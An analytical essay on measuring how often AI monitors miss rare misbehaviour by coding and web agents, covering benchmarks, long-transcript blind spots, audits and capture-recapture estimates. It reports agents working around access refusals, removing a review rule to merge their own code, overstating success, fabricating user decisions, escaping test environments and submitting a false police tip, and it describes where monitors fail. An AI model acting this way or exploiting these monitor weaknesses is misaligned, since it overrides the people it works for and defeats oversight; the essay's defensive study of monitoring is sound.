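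Three of these models had their highest miss rate on giving in to pressure, but sensitivity (d′) was lowest on specification gaming for every model in the table except GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek V3 missed only 10% of specification gaming, but it also flagged 65% of the harmless responses in that category, so its d′ was 0.90, compared with 1.25 for giving in to pressure. Those harmless responses answer prompts that contain a temptation to cheat, which may be why monitors flagged so many of them.

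Adding a few labelled examples to the prompt mostly shifted each model's threshold for flagging a case and hardly changed its ability to tell positive cases from negative ones. GPT-4o mini's miss rate fell from 36% to 18%, while its false alarm rate rose from 32% to 48%. DeepSeek V3's miss rate rose from 17% to 22%, while its false alarm rate fell from 41% to 35%.

### Training on known misbehaviour

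Yang and colleagues also trained small open models as monitors, using a collection of 153,581 labelled examples. Training Qwen3-4B on insecure code cut its miss rate for that kind of misbehaviour from 59% to 0%, with 3% false alarms. But its miss rate for specification gaming in coding tasks rose from 49% to 86%. Even after training on the whole collection, it missed 70%. They conclude that what a monitor learns from familiar misbehaviour does not carry over reliably to unfamiliar kinds.

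They found the same pattern in the larger Qwen3-8B. The next table shows its performance on specification gaming in code, with d′ and c calculated from the two error rates.

| Training data | Miss rate | False alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 47% | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| Insecure code | 90% | 1% | 1.05 | 1.80 |
| Answers that give in to pressure | 15% | 79% | 0.22 | −0.92 |

Training on insecure code doubled the miss rate, yet by this calculation the monitor became better at telling good responses from bad ones. It missed more because its threshold for flagging a response had risen sharply. After training on answers that give in to pressure, the monitor flagged nearly everything but was no better at telling good from bad. The estimate for insecure code is rough, because the 1% false alarm rate rests on at most four responses. Still, the failure to carry over seems to be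 at least partly due to the threshold.

A model trained on data with little misbehaviour should become stricter in this way, but the training sets also differed in content, so the experiment doesn't show that the share of misbehaviour caused these shifts. To test that, researchers could train copies of the same model on the same kinds of code, with a different proportion of insecure examples for each copy.

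### The limits of a half-and-half test

Each model in AutoMonitor-Bench judged one response at a time, so its input did not show that half of the responses were bad. The benchmark therefore cannot show whether monitors miss a larger share of misbehaviour when it is rare.

Testing monitors on an even split of harmless and misbehaving responses can also rank them in the wrong order for settings where misbehaviour is rare. DeepSeek V3 classified 71% of the responses correctly and GPT-4o mini 66%. If only 1% of responses contained misbehaviour and both monitors kept the same error rates on each kind of response, GPT-4o mini would be right 68% of the time and DeepSeek V3 59%, because almost all errors would be false alarms, which DeepSeek V3 raises more often.

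The test is also too small to measure the very low false alarm rates that matter in real use. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms on the 1,505 harmless responses, its true rate could still be as high as 0.2%. Where 1 response in 10,000 is bad, that rate would mean about 20 false alarms for every real case. However, false alarm rates may be higher on this test than in normal use, because each harmless response closely matches a bad one and such close matches are probably less common in ordinary traffic.

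Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) address part of this problem in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. They write that misuse is "a rare event in the real world, but not in a benchmark", so they avoid F1 scores, which, like the scores in TRACE, depend on the share of bad transcripts. They measure how much misuse a monitor catches while flagging less than 10% of harmless transcripts. This makes results comparable across datasets with different shares of misuse, but 10% is a generous limit. At a base rate of 1%, a monitor at that limit would raise about ten false alarms for every real case, even if it caught all the misuse.

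Their benchmark of about 6,200 transcripts also measures when a monitor raises its first flag, which counts only if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the harmful goal. Many monitors did well by ordinary measures, with areas under the curve of up to 0.99. But when a harmful goal was spread over several requests, all 17 monitor configurations were poor at raising their first flag in that period. Ordinary hit rates can therefore include flags that came too late to prevent the harm, or before anything harmful had happened.

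### What happened in 1,200 misses

A miss rate doesn't show whether a monitor overlooked the misbehaviour or saw it and let it pass. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, sorted 1,200 misses from six small monitors, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each monitor first selected suspicious parts of a transcript, then scored only those parts. The researchers set each threshold to flag 5% of harmless transcripts. They then gave the monitors automatically generated notes on what each command did and whether the task allowed it.

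| What the monitor did | Misses | Caught with the notes |
|---|---|---|
| Did not notice the harmful action | 621 | 24% |
| Noticed only part of it | 34 | 21% |
| Described it but accepted an innocent explanation | 273 | 23% |
| Recognised it but gave too low a score | 272 | 32% |

In nearly half of the misses, the monitor had described at least some of what happened. Lowering the threshold would catch some of these but cause more false alarms. The notes sharply reduced how many actions monitors failed to notice, but turned only about a quarter of all misses into alerts. In many of the other cases, the monitor now noticed the action but excused it or scored it too low. Improving a monitor's attention alone may therefore help less than hoped.

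These proportions probably don't apply to ordinary misbehaviour, since researchers had revised the transcripts to make them look less suspicious to monitors. The sorting also relies on what a monitor wrote, and a monitor may have registered something it didn't mention, just as people who deny having seen the gorilla may still have registered it.

### After 800,000 tokens of harmless activity

The transcripts of coding agents often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier monitoring benchmarks rarely went beyond 100,000. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) tested how the extra length affects detection by Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1, using instructions similar to those Anthropic uses to check transcripts after the fact. The models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when the actions followed 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as when they occurred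 on their own.

Readers can infer little about the absolute miss rates from such ratios. A thirtyfold rise is possible only if the monitor originally missed at most 3.3% of the actions, while a twofold rise could be from 2% to 4% or from 40% to 80%.

Martin and Roger adjusted the prompts until each model flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts. They asked the models only for yes-or-no answers and did not measure the false alarm rates precisely, so they consider comparisons of one model at different lengths more reliable than comparisons between models. These choices also make it hard to tell whether a monitor has become less sensitive or its criterion has become stricter. If a monitor's miss rate rises from 3% to 30% while its false alarm rate stays at 1%, its d′ has fallen from 4.2 to 2.9. If the same rise comes only from a stricter criterion, its false alarm rate must have dropped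 from 1% to about 0.01%. Measuring a rate that low would take tens of thousands of very long transcripts. Thomson and colleagues raised the same difficulty about human vigilance tasks in which false alarms are rare from the start.

More written reasoning usually improved detection. In one of the hardest conditions, the detection rate fell to 5% without extended reasoning, while Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning did much better. But Opus 4.6 did not use a larger reasoning allowance when given one, and a larger allowance did not help GPT-5.4 find the subtle actions.

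Reminders after every step of the transcript to look for dangerous actions helped the models find obvious ones, but not subtle ones in the hardest condition. Checking the transcript several times as it grew also improved detection, and more frequent checks helped more.

If each check rereads everything so far, checking an 800,000-token transcript at 20 evenly spaced points means reading 8.4 million tokens, more than ten times as many as a single check at the end. False alarms can also add up. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless transcripts, and the errors were independent, 20 checks would flag 18% of them. The real figure would be lower because successive checks read mostly the same text, but an operator should still set the false alarm limit for the whole series rather than for each check.

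Training helped less. Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 on transcripts that closely resembled their test with obvious actions, and it improved a lot on that test but not significantly on the one with subtle actions. Training it to find policy breaches in invented business records, such as a log of approved spending, slightly improved its results on the obvious actions and worsened them on the subtle ones. As with AutoMonitor-Bench, training helped mostly on cases like those in the training data.

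### Monitors that suspect everyone

Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) found in *Paranoid Monitors* that long transcripts can also make harmless behaviour look suspicious. They had seven Claude models, from the 3.5 to the 4.5 generation, review transcripts of an agent that made payments for a user. In the harmful transcripts, the agent broke the user's instructions, for example by paying from the wrong budget. Each harmful transcript had a harmless counterpart. The monitors rated suspicion from 1 to 5, and the researchers defined the "suspicion gap" as the average score of the harmful transcripts minus that of the harmless ones.

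The gap between the average suspicion scores for harmful and harmless transcripts shrank as transcripts grew. Beyond 30,000 tokens, the monitors could rate harmless transcripts as more suspicious than harmful ones, and above 50,000 tokens the gap was close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers describe this as paranoia, but a monitor that only became more suspicious would raise both averages and leave the gap about the same. A gap of zero means that the average scores no longer distinguish harmful transcripts from harmless ones, which is better evidence of lost sensitivity than of a lower threshold.

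Some monitors also refused to answer. For one kind of violation, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to judge any transcript of up to 40,000 tokens and refused at least 80% of the longer ones. It seems to have treated the task as a request to help with money laundering. An operator who counts a refusal as a pass would miss all of these cases.

As a remedy, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues split the work between two models. The first reads the whole transcript and lists the facts relevant to a rule, without judging them, in what they call a ledger. The second sees only the ledger and gives the suspicion score. On transcripts longer than 50,000 tokens, this raised Sonnet 4.5's gap from about 0 to more than 1.5 for most kinds of violation. All seven models improved at detecting broken spending restrictions, though the weakest, Haiku 3.5, gained little on more complex violations. The ledger's neutral wording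 prevented refusals, but it sometimes removed the details that made a pattern look suspicious.

The comparison favours the ledger because its instructions named the kind of facts to extract for each violation. The ordinary monitor received a general prompt, which told it that actions without explicit authorisation were not suspicious. Some of the ledger's benefit may come from its more specific instructions, so a fairer test would give the same instructions to a single-stage monitor. A ledger designed for known rules could also omit an offence that nobody had anticipated.

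*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) shows that a specific instruction alone can improve monitors' judgments. Monitors had to judge whether an assistant had given a user someone else's personal data. In the easiest cases, the value was of the wrong kind, such as a blood group in place of an address, and a 20-line program caught them all. Nine models, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 61%, where guessing would score 50%. Adding one sentence that asked whether the value was of the right kind raised the average of seven of them from 59% to 84%.

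### The comparison with human vigilance

Martin and Roger's result resembles the vigilance decrement in people, and some of the remedies look similar too. A break restored the performance of the people in Mackworth's experiments and an encouraging telephone call improved it, and reminders help language-model monitors.

The comparison is imperfect because Mackworth's watchers had to respond to each skip as it happened, while a monitor usually answers once, after the whole transcript, and so also has to pick out one action from everything it has read. Martin and Roger found that models could recognise the obvious actions if the transcript ended immediately afterwards, even with the earlier text still in place. A watcher whose attention had failed would have missed the skip at the time. Models missed subtle actions more often after a long harmless stretch, which fits the comparison better but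 can be explained without anything like tiredness.

The errors also differ, in that people usually report less as a watch goes on, so their false alarms fall along with their hits, whereas the monitors in *Paranoid Monitors* grew more suspicious of harmless transcripts. Length doesn't affect all models the same way either. Xu lengthened sessions from 2 to 64 turns, and gave the monitors a second run for comparison and a rule for comparing the two. Only two of seven models got worse, by up to 39 percentage points, and the others stayed level or improved.

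### Separating length from rarity

Adding harmless activity to a transcript makes it longer and also makes bad actions a smaller share of it. If one of N actions is bad, the share is 1/N, so length and share always change together and no statistical analysis can separate their effects. To separate them, the experimenter has to vary the number of bad actions as well.

A suitable experiment would need at least three conditions, shown here with invented numbers.

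| Condition | Length in tokens | Bad actions | Share of actions that are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 20,000 | 1 of 100 | 1% |
| Long, rare | 820,000 | 1 of 4,100 | 0.02% |
| Long, common | 820,000 | 41 of 4,100 | 1% |

The long, common condition is the missing control. Comparing it with the short condition would show the effect of length, and comparing it with the long, rare condition would show the effect of rarity. The same bad action should appear in all three. The monitor should list every bad action it finds, because a single verdict on the whole transcript would be much easier to get right with 41 chances to notice something. The researchers would also need harmless versions to count false alarms.

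One problem is that 40 further offences not only indicate how common offences are but also give good evidence that this particular agent can't be trusted. A further condition could lengthen the text without adding any actions, for instance by including long documents that the agent only reads. If misses rose just as much in that condition, rarity could not explain the increase.

Experiments on simpler tasks have tried to isolate the effect of length. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested 18 models on questions about a sentence placed in increasing amounts of irrelevant text. Performance fell as the text grew, even though the sentence and the question stayed the same. When the surrounding text came from essays, models found a sentence on an unrelated topic more easily than one that blended in, which supports the idea that unusual things stand out. But the topic made hardly any difference when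 the text came from research papers.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) found in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that longer input can lower a model's performance even when the model has located the information it needs. With 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text added, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 exam questions word for word, but its accuracy on them dropped by 24%. Adding 30,000 blank spaces instead also lowered GPT-4o's score, by 7 points on arithmetic problems but only 1 point on the exam questions.

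Another test hid the extra text from the model but left a gap where it had been, and accuracy fell again. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, objects that training never includes such gaps. When Liu asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to find a code number in 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 46 points with hidden filler but did not fall when the same filler was visible. However, visible blank spaces lowered this model's score on exam questions from 59% to 36%, so length alone can still interfere with reasoning.

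Liu proposes that the content of the added text matters more than its amount, because of how a language model distributes its attention. The share that goes to the relevant passage is:

share = e^s / (e^s + sum of e^(score) over all other tokens)

Suppose the passage's relevance score, s, makes e^s equal to 1,000, and each of 30,000 unrelated tokens adds 0.01 to the sum. The passage still gets 1,000/1,300, or 77%, of the attention. Ten rival passages with the same score would reduce its share to 9%. In Liu's tests on five small models, this share explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss, while length explained 2% to 8%. Liu measured attention but did not manipulate it, so the result does not prove that lost attention caused the errors.

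In Liu's tests, the filler that lowered accuracy most was statements giving a different code for the same item. A reader who sees two codes for one item can't know which is right, so many of these errors come from the contradiction rather than a failure to find the code. Statements of the same form about other items lowered accuracy only slightly, at least up to 2,048 tokens. Routine commands in a transcript are more like the statements about other items, since they resemble a dangerous command without contradicting it.

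The experiment closest to the missing control used abusive sentences instead of agents' actions. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B numbered lists of social-media posts and comments and asked which were harmful. They varied the length from 600 to 6,000 tokens and the share of harmful text from 5% to 50%. At any given length, the models missed a larger share of the harmful sentences when these were rarer. They also missed a larger share in longer lists. Adding harmless sentences to a fixed number of harmful ones, which makes the list longer and the harmful sentences rarer, also raised the miss rate.

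The effect of rarity looks like a change of criterion. In these lists, the models flagged about as many sentences as were really harmful. When the two numbers are equal, there is one false alarm for every miss. If half the sentences are harmful, the miss rate then equals the false alarm rate. If 5% are harmful, there are 19 harmless sentences for each harmful one, so the false alarm rate is a nineteenth of the miss rate. As harmful sentences became rarer, the miss rate therefore rose and the false alarm rate fell, as in the human low-prevalence effect.

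This is the strongest sign so far that rarity within an input can make language models miss more, and it conflicts with the behaviour of Llama 3.3 70B, which included more papers in batches where relevant ones were rare. But the three models are small and old, and the researchers drew new sentences for each list instead of keeping the targets fixed. The instructions to output nothing when unsure may also have encouraged short answers. Lists of unrelated sentences also differ greatly from the record of an agent at work. A short search in December 2026 found no repeat of this experiment or Martin and Roger's on the latest models.

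## Records from monitors in use

A company can count what its monitor flags in real use, but it has to estimate what the monitor misses.

### A thousand alerts in tens of millions of sessions

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures from a monitor that checks the coding agents its own staff use. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*, reports that the monitor had reviewed tens of millions of sessions over five months. It runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the agent's reasoning as well as its messages and commands, and finishes its review within 30 minutes of a session ending. About 1,000 sessions triggered moderate-severity alerts, which staff investigated. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

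Even if "tens of millions" means only 10 million, at most 1 session in 10,000 produced a moderate alert. The rate for ordinary work was lower still, because many alerts came from staff deliberately provoking misbehaviour to test the system. OpenAI's findings suggest that its agents can be too quick to work around restrictions when trying to finish a task. In one case, an agent that was denied access tried several ways around the refusal before complying. OpenAI found that its own instructions had encouraged this and rewrote them, which made similar cases rarer but did not end them.

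Up to 0.1% of the traffic, mostly from unusual or local setups, was not covered by the monitor. In 10 million sessions, that could be as many as 10,000 sessions, or ten times the number of alerts.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every case employees reported separately. This is encouraging, but it does not give the miss rate, because employees report only what they notice. Suppose 1,000 sessions contain misbehaviour, which is blatant in 200 and subtle in 800. Employees report 20 of the blatant cases and none of the subtle ones. If the monitor catches all of the blatant cases and 30% of the subtle ones, it flags everything employees reported but misses 560 of the 1,000 cases.

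The number of reports matters too. If employees had reported only ten cases, and these were typical of all misbehaviour, a monitor that missed a quarter of cases would have had a 6% chance of catching all ten. Some of the reported cases may also have been unusually easy for the monitor to catch, because an employee who notices misbehaviour may complain to the agent, and the complaint becomes part of the transcript that the monitor reads.

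The monitor also found incidents that employees had not reported, so their reports do not cover every incident. OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how much its monitor misses in real traffic.

### How the definition changes the rate

In Zhang's study of 8,600 coding sessions, the monitor marked severe weakening of review or monitoring in 1.9% of the public sessions and severe overstatement of success in 1.8%. The first figure is at least 190 times OpenAI's rate of moderate alerts. The agents, users and severity scales all differed, so this gap doesn't show that OpenAI's monitor missed nearly everything. Transluce's own sessions, judged by the same definition as the public ones, had a rate of 0.0% for weakened review.

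Zhang counted a case as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences. In one severe case, an agent removed a rule that required a reviewer's approval, merged its own code into the main version of a project, and then restored the rule. Another agent skipped the automatic checks on a change that a person still had to review. Zhang counted this as weakening review, but not as severe. In a severe case of overstatement, all sixteen answers to an agent's questions to the user came back empty, but the agent recorded specific decisions as if the user had made them.

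Smaller choices in the definition also affect the rate. An agent that bypassed a check was counted even if it told the user or later undid the bypass, but not if the user had knowingly authorised it. Honest mistakes and cases with unclear consequences were not classed as severe.

A different denominator would also change the rate. Many sessions had no review process that an agent could weaken. If only a quarter of all sessions had one, 1.9% of all sessions would be 7.6% of the sessions where the offence was possible. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's sessions contained explicit rules about code review. Without this user, the rate would fall to roughly 1%, assuming the user contributed only a small share of the sessions.

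The monitor was Claude Opus 5, which followed detailed instructions for each kind of misbehaviour. Claude Fable drafted the instructions, and the researchers rewrote them by hand where necessary. They tested the instructions on 100 randomly chosen sessions, inspected cases marked as severe, and compared the results with a small set that people had labelled. After several rounds of revision, they had GPT-5.6 Sol make the best case for the agent's innocence in every session marked as severe and decide whether to overturn the verdict. They reviewed the cases where the two models disagreed themselves and revised the instructions again.

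These checks were mainly meant to prevent false alarms, a sensible priority when targets are rare. If the monitor had wrongly marked 1% of harmless sessions as severe, those errors would make up about half of the 1.9%. But rereading flagged sessions cannot reveal severe cases that Opus 5 failed to flag. A random sample of 100 sessions would contain only about two severe cases of each kind, far too few to measure a miss rate.

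METR researchers noticed that GPT-5.6 Sol tended to adopt the agent's perspective, so the second model could have added misses by overturning correct verdicts. Zhang also found that misleading omissions were hard to spot, because the monitor had to check the whole transcript to confirm that something was missing. The study left out laziness for similar reasons.

### A false tip that took ten weeks to find

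Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude models acted on real websites in ways nobody intended. Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal impact.

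One of the forms was for sending the Philadelphia police tips about unsolved murders. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it reached a page about a killing. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. The police website marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

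Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). That was 72 days after Claude submitted it. Anthropic told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

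A monitor can have missed the tip only if it read the transcript. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that its work on monitoring had neglected evaluations. It had watched some high-risk evaluations, sometimes in real time, but had generally only run automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. The July transcript may not have been in the sample, or a monitor may have read it and either passed it or flagged it to a person who took no action. The public record does not show which of these happened, so the case is evidence of slow detection but not of a monitor's misjudgement.

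A company can miss far more misbehaviour by reviewing only a small sample of transcripts than by using a poor monitor. Suppose it reviews 10% of its transcripts with a monitor that catches 80% of the bad ones it checks. Of every 100 bad transcripts, the company leaves 90 unreviewed, and the monitor catches 8 and misses 2. Switching to a perfect monitor would raise the number caught from 8 to 10, whereas reviewing every transcript with the existing monitor would raise it to 80.

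If a monitor did read the transcript, its instructions may not have covered the false tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". A monitor that checked only for breaches of those rules could have read the transcript correctly and still not flagged it. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring can "reliably catch behaviors like these".

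In its August account, Anthropic says automated monitors flagged flawed training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. Human reviewers dismissed some of these flags as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in use longer. Rarity is unlikely to explain these mistakes, because in April Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments it was using.

### An incident outside the first search

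Anthropic has also described a search that missed an incident because no monitor was given the transcript. In July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts for similar incidents and found three in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the AI agent that did the searching overlooked a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Staff found the set in August while gathering material for METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

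This is a miss by the monitoring process as a whole. It resembles a radiologist missing a tumour in a part of an X-ray they never looked at, although nothing suggests that the agent stopped early because it expected to find little.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for a closer reading. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. Finding all four is a useful but very small check, since a search that missed 40% of such incidents would still have a 13% chance of finding all four. Claude did not read the other 98% of transcripts, so the result depends heavily on the initial scan.

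Anthropic could still have missed less serious cases, because it was looking for incidents as bad as the four it knew about. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that legal duties to report an incident begin only when a company knows about it. Undetected cases will therefore be missing from official incident records too.

### Auditing cleared transcripts

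The most direct way to look for misses is to have people read a random sample of the transcripts that the monitor cleared. When misbehaviour is rare, the sample will usually contain none, but that result still limits how common misses can be. If a share p of cleared transcripts is bad, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is:

P(none found) = (1 − p)ⁿ

The upper limit of a 95% confidence bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For large samples, it is very close to:

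p = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a random sample of n transcripts contains no misbehaviour, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of misbehaviour is about 3/n. Suppose a monitor clears 10 million transcripts, and auditors read a random 3,000 of them and find no misbehaviour. The upper limit is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, so the cleared transcripts could still include 10,000 that contain misbehaviour.

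The miss rate could be higher than the 0.1% figure suggests. Suppose the same monitor also raised 1,000 correct alerts. The table shows what we could conclude from audits of different sizes if each found no missed misbehaviour.

| Cleared transcripts audited | Most misses among 10 million | Highest miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 10,000 | 91% |
| 30,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 120,000 | 250 | 20% |
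| 300,000 | 100 | 9% |

At ten minutes per transcript, the smallest audit would take 500 hours. Showing that the monitor misses no more than 20% would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work for one person.

These limits hold only if auditors recognise all the misbehaviour they read. If they recognise only half of it, every limit on the number of misses doubles. Using another language model as the auditor makes it practical to check large samples, but that model may miss the same misbehaviour as the monitor.

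Finding one bad transcript in a sample of 3,000 would suggest about 3,300 misses among the 10 million, but the 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 80 to 19,000.

If the monitor gives scores, auditors can concentrate on transcripts just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common. Suppose 100,000 of the 10 million have such scores, and auditors find 10 bad transcripts in a random 2,000 of them. That suggests about 500 misses in this group. If they also read a random 1,000 of the other 9.9 million and find nothing, the upper limit from the rule of three is still almost 30,000 misses there. Concentrating on suspicious transcripts is a good way to find misses and learn from them, but it does little to rule out misses among transcripts that scored as innocent, as they would if the monitor misread or overlooked the evidence.

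### Planting known cases

Operators can estimate how often a monitor misses rare misbehaviour by planting transcripts they know to be bad, as airports do with artificial threats in baggage. If a monitor misses 40 of 200 planted cases, its estimated miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 26%. The precision of the estimate depends on the number of planted cases, not on how rare misbehaviour is in the surrounding traffic. Planting harmless transcripts that look suspicious would also help measure false alarms.

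The result applies to real misbehaviour only if the planted cases resemble it. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but Tarre notes OpenAI's warning that the test was in several ways easier than real use. OpenAI's staff also in effect planted cases when they provoked misbehaviour during the five months of monitoring. Dividing the number of alerts from those sessions by the number of attempts that produced misbehaviour would give a hit rate for this kind of case.

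A known hit rate would also make it easier to interpret the absence of alerts at the highest severity. If a monitor catches half of the real cases at that level, and catches each independently, five cases would have about a 97% chance of producing at least one alert. If it catches only one in twenty, it would take 68 cases to reach the same chance. Independence is doubtful, though, because a model that schemed in a way the monitor could not recognise might do so many times without raising any alert.

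Planted cases can also test the people who handle alerts. If the monitor flags a planted case and a reviewer dismisses it, the system as a whole has missed the case, but a test of the monitor alone would count it as caught. Reviewers should not know which cases are planted, just as the radiologists in the mammography study did not know which cases the researchers had added.

### Comparing what two detectors find

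Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, and seeing how many of a second catch already have marks. The same method can estimate how many bad transcripts two detectors have both missed. If one finds a cases, the other finds b, and m cases appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

N = a × b / m

Suppose one monitor finds 80 real cases and another finds 60, and 48 cases are on both lists. The estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48, or 100. Together the monitors found 92, which leaves about 8 that neither found, and the first monitor's miss rate is about 20%. People must first confirm that the cases are real, because false alarms on either list would distort the estimate.

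The formula assumes that each detector is no more likely to find a case if the other has found it. Language models trained on similar text probably violate this assumption, since a case that is easy for one to detect is often easy for another. When detectors tend to miss the same cases, the method underestimates misses. For example, if another 100 cases were too subtle for either monitor to find, the two lists and the estimate of 100 would not change, but the true total would be 200 and the first monitor's miss rate would be 60%.

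OpenAI's comparison with employee reports is an extreme example because every case on the employees' list was also on the monitor's. That makes m equal to b, so the formula gives N = a, an estimate that the monitor missed nothing. This would be accurate only if employees were as likely to notice a subtle case as a blatant one.

Detectors that rely on different evidence are less likely to share blind spots. A company could compare the findings of a monitor that reads transcripts with network logs or with complaints from the owners of affected websites. OpenAI runs several monitors on each session, some of them based on older models, and could compare their findings, though these monitors may share more blind spots. In Zhang's study, the second model judged only cases that the first had marked as severe. Estimating misses from the overlap between the two models' findings would have required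 the second model to judge all the sessions without seeing the first model's verdicts.

Outside evidence can fail too, as when the police website marked Claude's tip as spam. A random audit comes closest to an independent detector, because a subtle case is as likely to be selected as a blatant one. But if a monitor had found 1,000 cases among 10 million transcripts, a random sample of 3,000 would contain only 0.3 of them on average, so the monitor's and the audit's lists of cases would usually have none in common.
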